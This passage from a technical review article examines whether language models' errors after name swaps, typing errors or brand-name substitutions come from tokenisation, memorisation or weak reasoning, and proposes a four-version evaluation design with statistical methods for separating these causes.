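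Renaming can also damage the text by accident. In one part of the study, the researchers gave models the opening of a solution with its variables already renamed. In one problem, the program replaced the variable "a" with "coefalpha" but also replaced the English word "a", so "a randomly chosen point" became "coefalpha randomly chosen point". Models often repaired the sentence without comment and also restored the original variable names. Such damage was rare, but automatically replacing the name "Will" or "Grace" in a test could cause the same problem.

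### Typing errors

A typing error usually splits a word into more tokens and removes some information about the intended word. Most readers will recognise "Nacny" as a misspelling of "Nancy", but if one mention of "Nancy" becomes "Nanny", the problem may seem to involve a second person. A wrong answer could then come from the changed tokens or from real ambiguity in the problem.

Typing errors had little measured effect in *BioPulse-QA* (2026), a set of biomedical questions. It scores answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and incorrect content. In eight comparisons across GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, typing errors lowered F1 by 0.01 once and made no difference in the other seven. Rewording a question could matter more, and one paraphrase raised Gemini's score from 0.65 to 0.80. The typing errors presumably changed the tokens too, so these models must have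 handled both the new splits and the missing information.

Heavier damage is harder to undo. Hou and colleagues asked models to restore text in which some letters had been replaced with similar-looking characters. GPT-5 restored 91% of the texts exactly. The smaller o4-mini restored 47% with high reasoning effort and 20% with low effort, though even its low-effort versions were mostly close to the original. Exact restoration is also a much stricter test than a word problem, which a model may answer correctly despite misreading a few words.

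### Brand and generic drug names

Most medicines have a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and one or more brand names, such as Advil. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions, and two physicians reviewed the results. Accuracy fell by an average of 4%. Llama-3-70B's accuracy dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models were more than 97% accurate when asked directly which brand name matched which generic name.

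They suggest that the models had memorised some of the questions. They searched a large public collection of training text and found overlaps with 99% of the test questions in one exam set, MedQA, but only 34% in the other, MedMCQA. Yet accuracy fell more on MedMCQA. If new names simply disrupted memorised questions, we would expect accuracy to fall more on MedQA, unless the models remembered those questions so well that one changed name hardly mattered.

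The study did not examine how the tokenisers split the names, and there are other good explanations. Generic names are more common in training text, and their endings often indicate the type of drug. The ending "-cillin" marks a group of antibiotics and "-profen" a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, so changing "ibuprofen" to "Advil" removes a clue.

Models do use such clues, according to Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology* (unrelated to the 2020 study of grammar correction with the same main title). They invented drugs such as "dimicillin", and models often described them as real antibiotics. For real drugs, they measured how much of the model's apparent knowledge came from the ending alone:

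$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{nonsense}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{nonsense}}}$$

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct description of the drug. The three probabilities are for a made-up name with the real ending, a completely made-up name and the real name. If they are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the ending alone produces three quarters of the real name's effect. The researchers averaged the score over ten made-up versions of each drug name.

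In a multiple-choice test of 653 drugs, Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending of the name for 206 and on the full name for 157. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 relied mainly on the ending for 12–18% of the drugs and showed little sign of specific knowledge about another 51–59%. The wider test of invented drugs included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini but did not repeat the swap between generic and brand names. Nobody appears to have published results for that swap on newer models, so the 4% loss describes models from 2024.

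### Why digits and letters are a poor guide to names

If a tester replaces every "Nancy" in the pencil problem with "Person A", the answer is still 26, because the name only shows who has the pencils. The problem has no solution if the tester replaces 12 with "Number A". A model doesn't need to know how to spell "Nancy" to solve the problem, but it must know what is inside the token [12] to calculate with it, just as it must know what is inside [berry] to count its r's.

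The output also differs, because the model has to work out the digits of a sum, while a name is already in the question. Splitting a name therefore may not have a large effect, even though regrouping digits or separating letters does.

Some questions depend on a name's spelling, such as which of two names comes first alphabetically or has more letters, but ordinary word problems seldom do.

Names in code and mathematical variables are closer comparisons, because they are mostly labels too. Changing them usually moved average accuracy by no more than about three points, although a larger share of individual answers changed. This is similar to the median loss of 1.6 points in English when only the names in maths problems were changed. But the edits to code and variables also changed how familiar or meaningful the labels were, so even these losses can't be attributed to tokenisation alone.

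## Does an error after a name change show a lack of reasoning?

Suppose a model solves the pencil problem about Nancy but fails it when her name is spelled Nancie. Some researchers would conclude that the model never understood the problem, because anyone who can work out how many pencils are left can do so whatever the owner is called. On this view, a solver that depends on the name is probably matching the question to something it has seen before. Others reply that the cause of the error could have little to do with reasoning.

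### The argument from invariance

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, because an agent could reach a familiar one by repeating steps it had memorised. They suspect that language models do something closer to repeating memorised steps on GSM8K, finding similar questions in their training data and imitating the solutions. They called it "both striking and concerning" that scores varied when only the names changed. Their reason was that they would not expect so much variation from a grade-school student who understood the maths, though they did not test any students.

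*A Peek into Token Bias* turned the same intuition into a statistical test. Its premise is that rewording a task without changing its logic should not change a capable reasoner's conclusion, except through random mistakes. A model has a *token bias* if a systematic change of wording shifts its answers in a predictable direction. "Token" here means a particular word, such as "Linda", so a model could have this bias even if its tokeniser kept every name whole. The study did not examine how tokenisers split words.

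The researchers generated new logic puzzles, many with help from GPT-4, and tested nine models on two versions of each. They compared results on the two versions with McNemar's test and corrected for running many tests. Most puzzles resembled the Linda puzzle and tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

In the best-known experiment, the models received one example before each of 500 new puzzles. It was either the Linda puzzle or a rewritten version about Bob:

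| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob | Change in accuracy with Bob (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | −53.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 253 | 18 | −47.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 110 | 13 | −19.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | −16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | +0.8 |

The models did these tests both with and without an instruction to think step by step, and the loss was significant in 16 of the 18 comparisons. These effects are very large, but the edit changed much more than the name. In the version printed in the appendix, Bob is a 29-year-old environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, and the correct option comes second, whereas it comes first for Linda. The paper's description of the test puzzles suggests that four of the five kinds also had the correct option first. Unless the researchers shuffled the options, a model that copied the position of the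 answer from the example would do well after Linda and badly after Bob. That would also be pattern matching, but the name would not be the cause.

The study's celebrity experiment came closer to a name swap. The researchers replaced names such as Taylor Swift with ordinary ones such as Lauren in 100 puzzles, expecting accuracy to rise. When Claude 3 Sonnet was given no examples, 33 of its answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. According to the text, every such test was significant, but the full results show significance in only 19 of 54. Thirteen of those 19 were among the 18 comparisons without examples.

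The study's syllogisms don't mention people. One example is "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; therefore some roses fade quickly," which doesn't follow because the flowers that fade quickly may not include any roses. Rewording "all" and "some" significantly lowered accuracy in 23 of 54 comparisons. Attributing the premises to respected sources such as Bloomberg and MIT changed 63 of GPT-4o's 200 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it changed 1 from right to wrong and 33 from wrong to right. So the models respond to wording that should make no difference, but most of this evidence concerns words other than names.

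### Famous puzzles in newer models

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight newer models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without extended reasoning. The models were almost perfect on most of the famous probability paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same problems were disguised in new stories.

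One puzzle looked like the Monty Hall problem but had the opposite answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal no prize, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a random unpicked door that hides a sheep. It reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want, so the contestant should not switch.

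The contestant should now stay. If the chosen door hides the wanted sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host does so half the time, and if it hides the ordinary sheep, never. The three cases were equally likely at the start, so the chance that the contestant already has the right door is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{2}+0} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Several models answered "switch". The obvious explanation is that they recalled the famous solution, since misreading the text would be unlikely to produce that particular error so often.

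*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme contrast in Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Jev answered the original conjunction puzzle correctly in all 500 attempts and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. On 30 further puzzles it was wrong 54% of the time, but it was right every time on 11 of them, so it can't simply have memorised one puzzle and failed all others. On two puzzles, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Imperatrice and colleagues say that their results do not establish memorisation.

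### Failing despite knowing how

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail a test on material they know well, and a cheat may pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence but tend to overlook that it can also fail despite having it. They call the causes of such failures auxiliary factors.

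One example is a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Models could complete patterns of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled task required counting positions in a list, which the models did badly, so the drop was weak evidence about analogical reasoning.

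A badly encoded name could be an auxiliary factor of this kind. A person reading quickly might mistake "Nichelle" for "Michelle", attribute one woman's pencils to the other and get a wrong total even though their arithmetic is correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenisation, along with prompt format and context length, among the factors that can affect a model's performance. Długosz and colleagues make a similar distinction for large numbers, arguing that arithmetic failures should not count as reasoning errors.

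If any failure can be attributed to some auxiliary factor, no test could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Anyone who makes this reply therefore needs independent evidence that the suggested factor caused the error. For names split into several tokens, this would mean showing that accuracy recovers when the same problem uses a matched single-token name.

Imperfect reliability is a simpler explanation. People who understand arithmetic still make mistakes, and nobody concludes from one mistake that they can't reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Expecting near-perfect scores from a model while overlooking human mistakes would be an example. This weakens Mirzadeh and colleagues' comparison with a student, because without results from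 real students, nobody knows how much students' scores would vary.

### When the edit changes the problem

A supposedly harmless edit can also change what a sensible reader infers. The main dispute about this concerns GSM-NoOp, another of Apple's tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

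Adding an irrelevant clause to a question lowered accuracy far more than changing the names did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65%. Some models still did badly after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

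The March 2026 rerun of GSM-Symbolic challenged this conclusion with tests of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 of the resulting questions were usable. Accuracy on these fell almost as much as in Apple's test.

They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of the 945 clauses was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It rated only 117 (12%) truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus, as a second judge, rated 36% of the clauses truly irrelevant, and the losses on those questions were also indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly making a reasonable guess that the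 extra information was there for a purpose.

Some of the rejected clauses did affect the answer. One stated that three of a basketball player's shots had been reclassified from three points to two, which changes the total. Other cases were less clear. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause about last month's sale price but accepted one about unpaid leave in an earlier month, although a careful reader would ignore both.

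The audit may also be circular, because a language model chose the questions and may have rejected the clauses that tend to mislead language models, leaving only the easy questions. Human judges would have made the audit more convincing. The kiwi question also counts against this defence, since few people would leave small kiwis out of a count of kiwis.

Still, these models did not use every extra number in their calculations, or they would have failed many of the 117 questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also added irrelevant context to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, and only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply. The large accuracy losses of 2024 are therefore poor evidence about current models.

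A name swap rarely changes a problem this much, but it can. In one question, Aleksandr replaced Amalia but the pronoun "her" was left in. A wrong answer to that question may come from a reasonable reading of its faulty wording.

### What each explanation predicts

Apart from faulty edits, this leaves three explanations for an error after a name swap: memorisation of the original question, poor encoding of the new name, and general unreliability. They predict different results for the same problem with its original name, a new single-token name and a matched split name:

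| Explanation | From the original to a new single-token name | From that name to a matched split name | Direction of the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accuracy falls | No further fall | Mostly right to wrong when the original name goes, balanced between new names |
| Poor encoding | No change | Accuracy falls, and falls further with more pieces | Mostly right to wrong when the name is split |
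| Unreliability | No change | No change | Balanced in every comparison |

The predictions for memorisation assume that the model needs the original name to recognise the problem. This may not be true, because some of the stronger models in Avena and colleagues' test recognised famous puzzles even when they were disguised. A model that recognises a GSM8K problem from its plot and numbers would still answer correctly after a name change, so a constant score does not rule out memorisation.

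Existing results fit a mixture of explanations. In GSM-Symbolic, scores with new names centred roughly on the original score, as expected if models are simply unreliable. The small median drop in accuracy that Xu and colleagues found in English could reflect some memorisation, or anything else that makes new names slightly harder. After Karim and colleagues' cultural changes, Phi-3 Medium went from right to wrong nearly as often as from wrong to right on the Pakistani version, which looks mostly like unreliability. Gemini 2.0 Flash's changes on the Haitian version were mostly from right to wrong. Testing whether poor encoding contributes would require a comparison between matched names, which is missing.

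Counting only the answers that go from right to wrong after a name change can't settle whether a model lacks reasoning. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed only the names in 341 GSM8K problems. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from right to wrong on 18% to 27% of the problems, which Han and colleagues treat as evidence of fragile reasoning. But they did not count answers that went from wrong to right, which could have been just as common.

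They also tried to repair 60 failures in each model caused by changes to names or number formats. They took the hidden states from the original question and substituted them at the positions where the changed question differed. This repaired 43 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result shows that the failures often began at the changed words. But it doesn't distinguish poor encoding from memorisation, because the repair removes the new wording and restores the familiar wording at the same time.

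Even clear evidence that a model has memorised answers would not prove that it lacks a general method, because it can have both. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Such a network can learn a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it memorised earlier interfere until further training removes them.

### Stable answers without reasoning

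A model that gives the same answer for every name may not be reasoning either. A simple program could solve the pencil problem by multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the rest. It would answer 26 for Nancy, Nancie or anyone else, because it doesn't use the names. If Nancy received 8 pencils from a friend instead of giving them away, the correct answer would be 42, but the program would still answer 26.

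So a test also needs edits that *should* change the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes such a version of the Linda puzzle. It keeps her name and story but adds that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second is certain because the question states it. The paper presents the response of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium". Changing "Linda" to another name would not have revealed this weakness. The altered Monty Hall problem works in the same way, since a model that has only learned to say "switch" would give the same wrong answer whatever names the problem used.

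### Whether reasoning has to be invariant

Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls invariance to surface changes a critical attribute of robust reasoning. If invariance is part of the definition, any error that a new name causes counts against the model, even if the problem lies in the tokenisation.

Millière and Rathkopf tie competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are. A giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, but a network with a general method could be, even if it sometimes failed. On this view the cause of an error matters, and they suggest asking whether it lies in the parts of the system that produce its correct answers.

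A model that fails to join [N][an][c][i][e] into one name has misread the question, but a model that reads the name correctly and then assigns Nancie the wrong number of pencils has failed at part of the problem, because word problems partly test keeping track of who has what. The final answer alone can't show which happened.

People also fail to meet the standard of strict invariance. *A Peek into Token Bias* takes the principle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on rational choice, but their experiments are famous for showing how often people violate it. In one, the share of people who chose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble fell from 72% to 22% when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. When Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev that problem, its share fell only from 100% to 97%. Jev had failed the edited conjunction puzzle 500 times out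 of 500, but it was far more consistent than people on this one test.

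## How should an evaluation separate tokenisation from reasoning?

To tell whether a model misread a name or failed to reason correctly, a tester has to compare versions of a question that differ in one respect at a time, using enough names and questions to distinguish a real effect from chance. The steps below do this for name swaps, and one of them requires an open model.

### Checking the edits and the tokens

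An evaluation should first confirm that each swap changes only the name. A character-by-character comparison of the two texts should find differences only inside the names, which catches stray spaces and lost possessives. Evaluators should then read every question. If a question uses "her", the new name should be a woman's, and if it involves two people, it should still be clear who has what. Evaluators should also work out the answer again from the template instead of copying it from the original, and leave out famous names, names that are also ordinary words, and questions that depend on how a name is spelled.

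Testers should check the questions for faults before anyone sees a model's answers, and remove any faulty question from every version of the test. If they check only the questions a model failed, the faulty questions it happened to get right stay in the test, and its measured accuracy is too high.

The next step is to run the complete prompt, including the markers that wrap a chat message, through each model's own tokeniser and save the token IDs as well as the counts. Every mention of a single-token name should be one token. The most likely exception is a name at the start of a question, where it has no space before it. Opening the question with another word, such as "Yesterday", avoids this. All the tokens outside the names should be the same in every version.

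### How much answers vary without an edit

A tester should ask the model each question several times before changing any names. Some answers will differ between runs, and the tester needs to know how many before attributing a difference to a name change.

A model's replies to the same prompt often vary even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

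The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. The differences inside a language model are usually far too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

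*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a near-tie between two words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know".

They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests handled together). With the 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a competition set of 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems it was 1.04 points, and for two instruction-tuned models it was 0.83 and 0.94. A shift of about one point from a change of hardware or batch size is not much smaller than the median loss of 1.6 points that Xu and colleagues found from new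 English names. With 32-bit numbers, the reasoning model's standard deviations on the two sets fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

The two studies disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads that finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines objects that the calculations behind a model's reply normally repeat exactly if the computer receives the same set of requests. It attributes the change to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A tester who repeats a question alone on an idle machine might therefore see no variation, then see plenty when the full test runs in large batches. The repeats should run under the same conditions as the test, with the versions mixed in random order so that a busy hour affects them all equally.

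Software changes can remove most of this variation, but they can slow the model down. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The remedy in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) brings outputs at different numerical precisions closer together but doesn't guarantee that they match.

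Near-ties between words remain even when a model's outputs are perfectly repeatable. If "know" and "have" are almost equally likely, even a harmless edit to the question could change which one the model picks. So a test of split names needs a second baseline, in which a different single-token name replaces the original. If changing "Emily" to "Sarah" flips as many answers as changing "Emily" to "Emilee", the flips have little to do with splitting.

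For the main test, Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars, or 32-bit numbers if there is only a single greedy run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the *temperature* (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) just to make results look steadier. Suppose a model solves a problem 55% of the time with one name and 45% with another. Repeated sampling would show a ten-point difference, but greedy decoding could make the model always right with the first name and always wrong with the second.

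Miller also calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance in a model's average score. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, running each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance, and running it four times removes half. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

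### Four versions of each question

The core of the design is to give the model each question in four versions. "Emily" and "Emilee", the example that Nayeem and Rafiei use, show how they fit together:

| Version | Name | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nancy | Whatever the tokeniser normally produces |
| New single-token name | Emily | [Emily] |
| Matched split name | Emilee | [Emi][lee] |
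| Recut name | Emily | Two pieces, such as [Em][ily], fed in as token numbers |

A real test would need two names closer in frequency, since Emily is much more common than the other name. Nayeem and Rafiei's 200 matched pairs would be a good start for the models whose tokenisers they used.

Comparing accuracy with the original name and with the new single-token name shows whether the model does better on the published wording. If the original name is also a single token, extra tokens can't explain a drop in accuracy. Memorisation is then the likely cause, but the new name could also have unhelpful associations. Using many new names makes that second explanation less likely.

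The difference in accuracy between the single-token name and the split one reflects everything that splitting does to a name in normal use, including any effect on how well the model learned it. But it also reflects any differences between the names that the matching missed, above all how often each appears in the training text.

Splitting "Emily" into different tokens changes the tokenisation without changing the text. However, a drop in accuracy may occur because the new split is unfamiliar to the model, and the comparison doesn't measure any harm that splitting did during training.

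The last two versions also differ in how the model writes the name. A model that receives "Emily" in two pieces will normally still write it as one token in its working, but it has to write "Emilee" in two pieces every time. The recut version therefore mainly tests whether the model can read a split name, while the matched split name also tests whether it can write one.

The tester should recut every mention of the name into as many pieces as its split partner has. Several cuts are worth trying, because Busigin and Pinter found that some are much harder for a model to recombine than others. The tester can also recut an ordinary word, such as "pencils", to add the same number of tokens. If accuracy falls as much as it does with the recut name, the problem is longer or stranger input in general.

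A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one, so it also needs a case where an effect is certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts its design from an earlier tool that used such positive controls, along with a null test on two samples from the same model. Here, the tester could split the whole question into different tokens, which lowered three models' accuracy on GSM8K by between 6 and 23 points. A test that can't detect that drop is very unlikely to detect the effect of changing a name.

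### Harder questions

Leading models now get nearly all grade-school problems right, which leaves little room for a name change to lower accuracy. The test should therefore include harder questions and treat difficulty as a separate factor, with all four versions at each level. Adding steps while keeping the same people and the same number of mentions makes the reasoning harder without changing how much the names matter. Questions that add people should form a separate set, because they also give the model more names to keep apart.

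If accuracy falls by the same amount for every version as the number of steps increases, the drop comes from the arithmetic or the reasoning, but if it falls more for names that are split into several tokens, splitting does more harm on problems with more steps.

Percentage points can mislead when comparing questions of different difficulty. Suppose a name split into several tokens lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3 at every difficulty level. Accuracy would fall from 98% to 97.3% on easy questions and from 60% to 52.6% on hard ones. The second drop is about ten times larger, though the change in log-odds is the same. The tester should check both scales before concluding that hard problems make a model more sensitive to names.

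### Byte-level models and other tokenisers

A byte-level model has no subword tokeniser and reads text one byte at a time, whereas byte-pair encoding merges bytes into larger tokens. The byte-level model reads "Emily" as five bytes and "Emilee" as six, so it splits both names into single bytes. If it also does worse with "Emilee", the cause is probably the name's rarity or associations rather than how it was split.

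The opposite result, where a byte-level model does equally well with both names, is harder to interpret because the model may also differ in training text or general ability. Some byte-level designs also group bytes into longer patches inside the network, and a patch boundary in the middle of a name could act much like a token split. The recut version can't be tested on a plain byte-level model, which has only one way to encode "Emily". The cleanest comparison would be between two models with the same size, design and training text, one with a subword tokeniser and one without.

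Ordinary models allow a similar check because their tokenisers split different names. Nayeem and Rafiei's counts imply that, in mid-sentence, Aya Expanse keeps whole at least 9,000 names that Qwen3 splits. A tester could give both models those names, along with other names that both keep whole. If only Qwen3 did worse on the first group, that would suggest the tokeniser was the cause, while a drop in both models would point to something else about the names. The comparison still wouldn't prove the cause, since a name may be rarer in one model's training text than in the other's.

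### When a model accepts only text

Many closed models accept only text, so the recut version cannot be run on them. Putting a hyphen or a space inside "Emily" would change the tokens, but it would also add a typing error to the text. The other three versions still work.

The tester first has to find out how the model's tokeniser splits each name. This is easy if the developer publishes the tokeniser. If a tool returns only the total number of tokens, the tester can add " Emily" to the end of a text that finishes with an ordinary word and see how much the total rises. An increase of one means the name is almost certainly a single token, and an increase of two means it takes two.

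Testers of a closed model cannot control the server's load, so repeated runs and a random order matter even more. They should also finish all the versions within a short period, in case the developer updates the model halfway through.

At best, such a test shows that the model does worse with split names than with similar single-token names. To argue that the splitting itself causes the difference, the tester would have to run the recut version on an open model and assume that the closed model behaves the same way.

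### Many names as well as many questions

If a tester puts "Emily" and "Emilee" into 5,000 questions and finds clearly lower accuracy with "Emilee", that is strong evidence about "Emilee". But it is only one example of a split name, and others might do no harm. Długosz and colleagues recount that in 1973 Herbert Clark warned language researchers against testing a few particular words and then treating the result as if it applied to words in general. He called this the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

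The remedy is to test many name pairs and to include the names in the statistical model in the same way as the questions. Długosz and colleagues had a random effect for each question template but none for names, which was reasonable for their purpose. A test of split names needs both:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + u_q + v_p + (\beta_1 + w_p + z_q)\cdot \text{Split}$$

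- Split is 0 for the single-token name in a pair and 1 for the split name.
- β<sub>0</sub> is the log-odds of a correct answer with a single-token name, for a typical question and pair.
- β<sub>1</sub> is the average effect of the split name, which is what the test is for.
- u<sub>q</sub> allows some questions to be harder than others, and v<sub>p</sub> does the same for name pairs.
- w<sub>p</sub> allows the effect of splitting to differ from pair to pair, and z<sub>q</sub> allows it to differ from question to question.

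The term w<sub>p</sub> addresses Clark's objection. If the loss from splitting varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average loss measured with one pair has a standard error of at least 2 points, no matter how many questions the tester adds. This part of the error falls to 2/√25, or 0.4 points, with 25 pairs and to 0.14 points with 200.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the same argument about the wording of prompts. Adding questions can make the usual error bars worse, because they shrink even though the result still depends on one choice of wording. In his tests of safety ratings and political labelling, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Most of the hidden variation in the safety test came from the choice of AI judge, and a maths test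 with an answer key doesn't need a judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that also has an answer key, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Names could matter just as little, and a small pilot would show whether to spend the budget on more names or more questions.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends including terms like w<sub>p</sub> and z<sub>q</sub> when the condition varies within a group, unless the model fails to converge. It also warns that any such method is highly unreliable with very few groups, giving the example of fewer than five language models. A test with three name pairs therefore provides little evidence about other pairs.

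The comparison itself should be paired, so that each question serves as its own control. Miller calculates the difference d between the two scores on each question, then the standard error of its average over n questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

This works for single answers and for averages over several runs.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that, without pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval's 164 problems for the result to be significant. With pairing and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging helps because, in most of the tests Wang examined, chance in the models' answers caused more noise than the choice of questions. Comparing a model with itself on two versions of a question should detect differences at least as small, since the two sets of scores are likely to be more alike than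 those of two different models.

### A worked example

Suppose that a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, each with its own matched pair of names and one answer per version. The model gets 900 right with the single-token names and 884 right with the split ones. Between the two versions, 38 answers flip from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, a net loss of 16 questions, or 1.6 points. McNemar's statistic is

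$$\frac{(38-22)^2}{38+22} = \frac{256}{60} \approx 4.27$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.04. With the continuity correction from the earlier formula, it becomes 15²/60, or 3.75, and the p-value is about 0.05. The two results fall on either side of the threshold of 3.84, so whether the loss is "significant" depends on a technical choice.

A confidence interval is more useful. The standard error of the difference is 0.77 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a loss of 3.1 points. The true loss could therefore be close to zero or large enough to matter.

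The change of name may not have caused all 60 flips, either. Suppose that asking the same questions twice with the single-token name flips 44 answers, 23 one way and 21 the other. Then nearly three quarters of the flips would happen without any change of name. Such flips tend to balance, so they do not explain the net loss of 16 well, but they make it harder to detect.

These calculations assume 1,000 independent pairs. If the tester had used 100 templates ten times each, some of the results would be correlated and the true standard error would be larger. In Miller's examples from real tests, accounting for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error of a model's score by 1.1 to 3.05. The factor may be smaller for paired differences, but if it were 2 here, the interval would run from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 4.6. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does these paired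 and grouped calculations.

How many pairs would give a clear answer? A simplified form of Miller's formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times f}{\delta^2}$$

where f is the share of pairs that flip and δ is the smallest loss worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size, called the *power* of the test. With 6% of pairs flipping and a loss of one point, n is 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.0001, or about 4,700.

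A test with 1,000 pairs can reliably detect only losses of about 2.2 points or more. A true loss of 1.6 points would reach significance only slightly more than half the time, and detecting a loss of half a point would take almost 19,000 pairs. Averaging several answers to each version reduces the number of pairs needed because it removes some of the background flips. Putting each of Nayeem and Rafiei's 200 name pairs into 24 questions would give 4,800 combinations, but the number required would be higher if the results cluster by name or question.

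To show that splitting does *no* harm, the tester has to decide beforehand how large a loss would still be negligible, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with equivalence bounds. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough, since a small test can easily produce one even if splitting does harm. If the limit is one percentage point either way, the result passes the standard check when its 90% confidence interval fits inside that range. With 4,700 independent pairs and 6% flips, the interval extends about 0.6 points on each side of the estimate, so a result close to zero would pass. With 1,000 pairs and the same flip rate, it extends 1.3 points on each side, so no result could pass.

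### What to report and what to conclude

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge how far the result applies:

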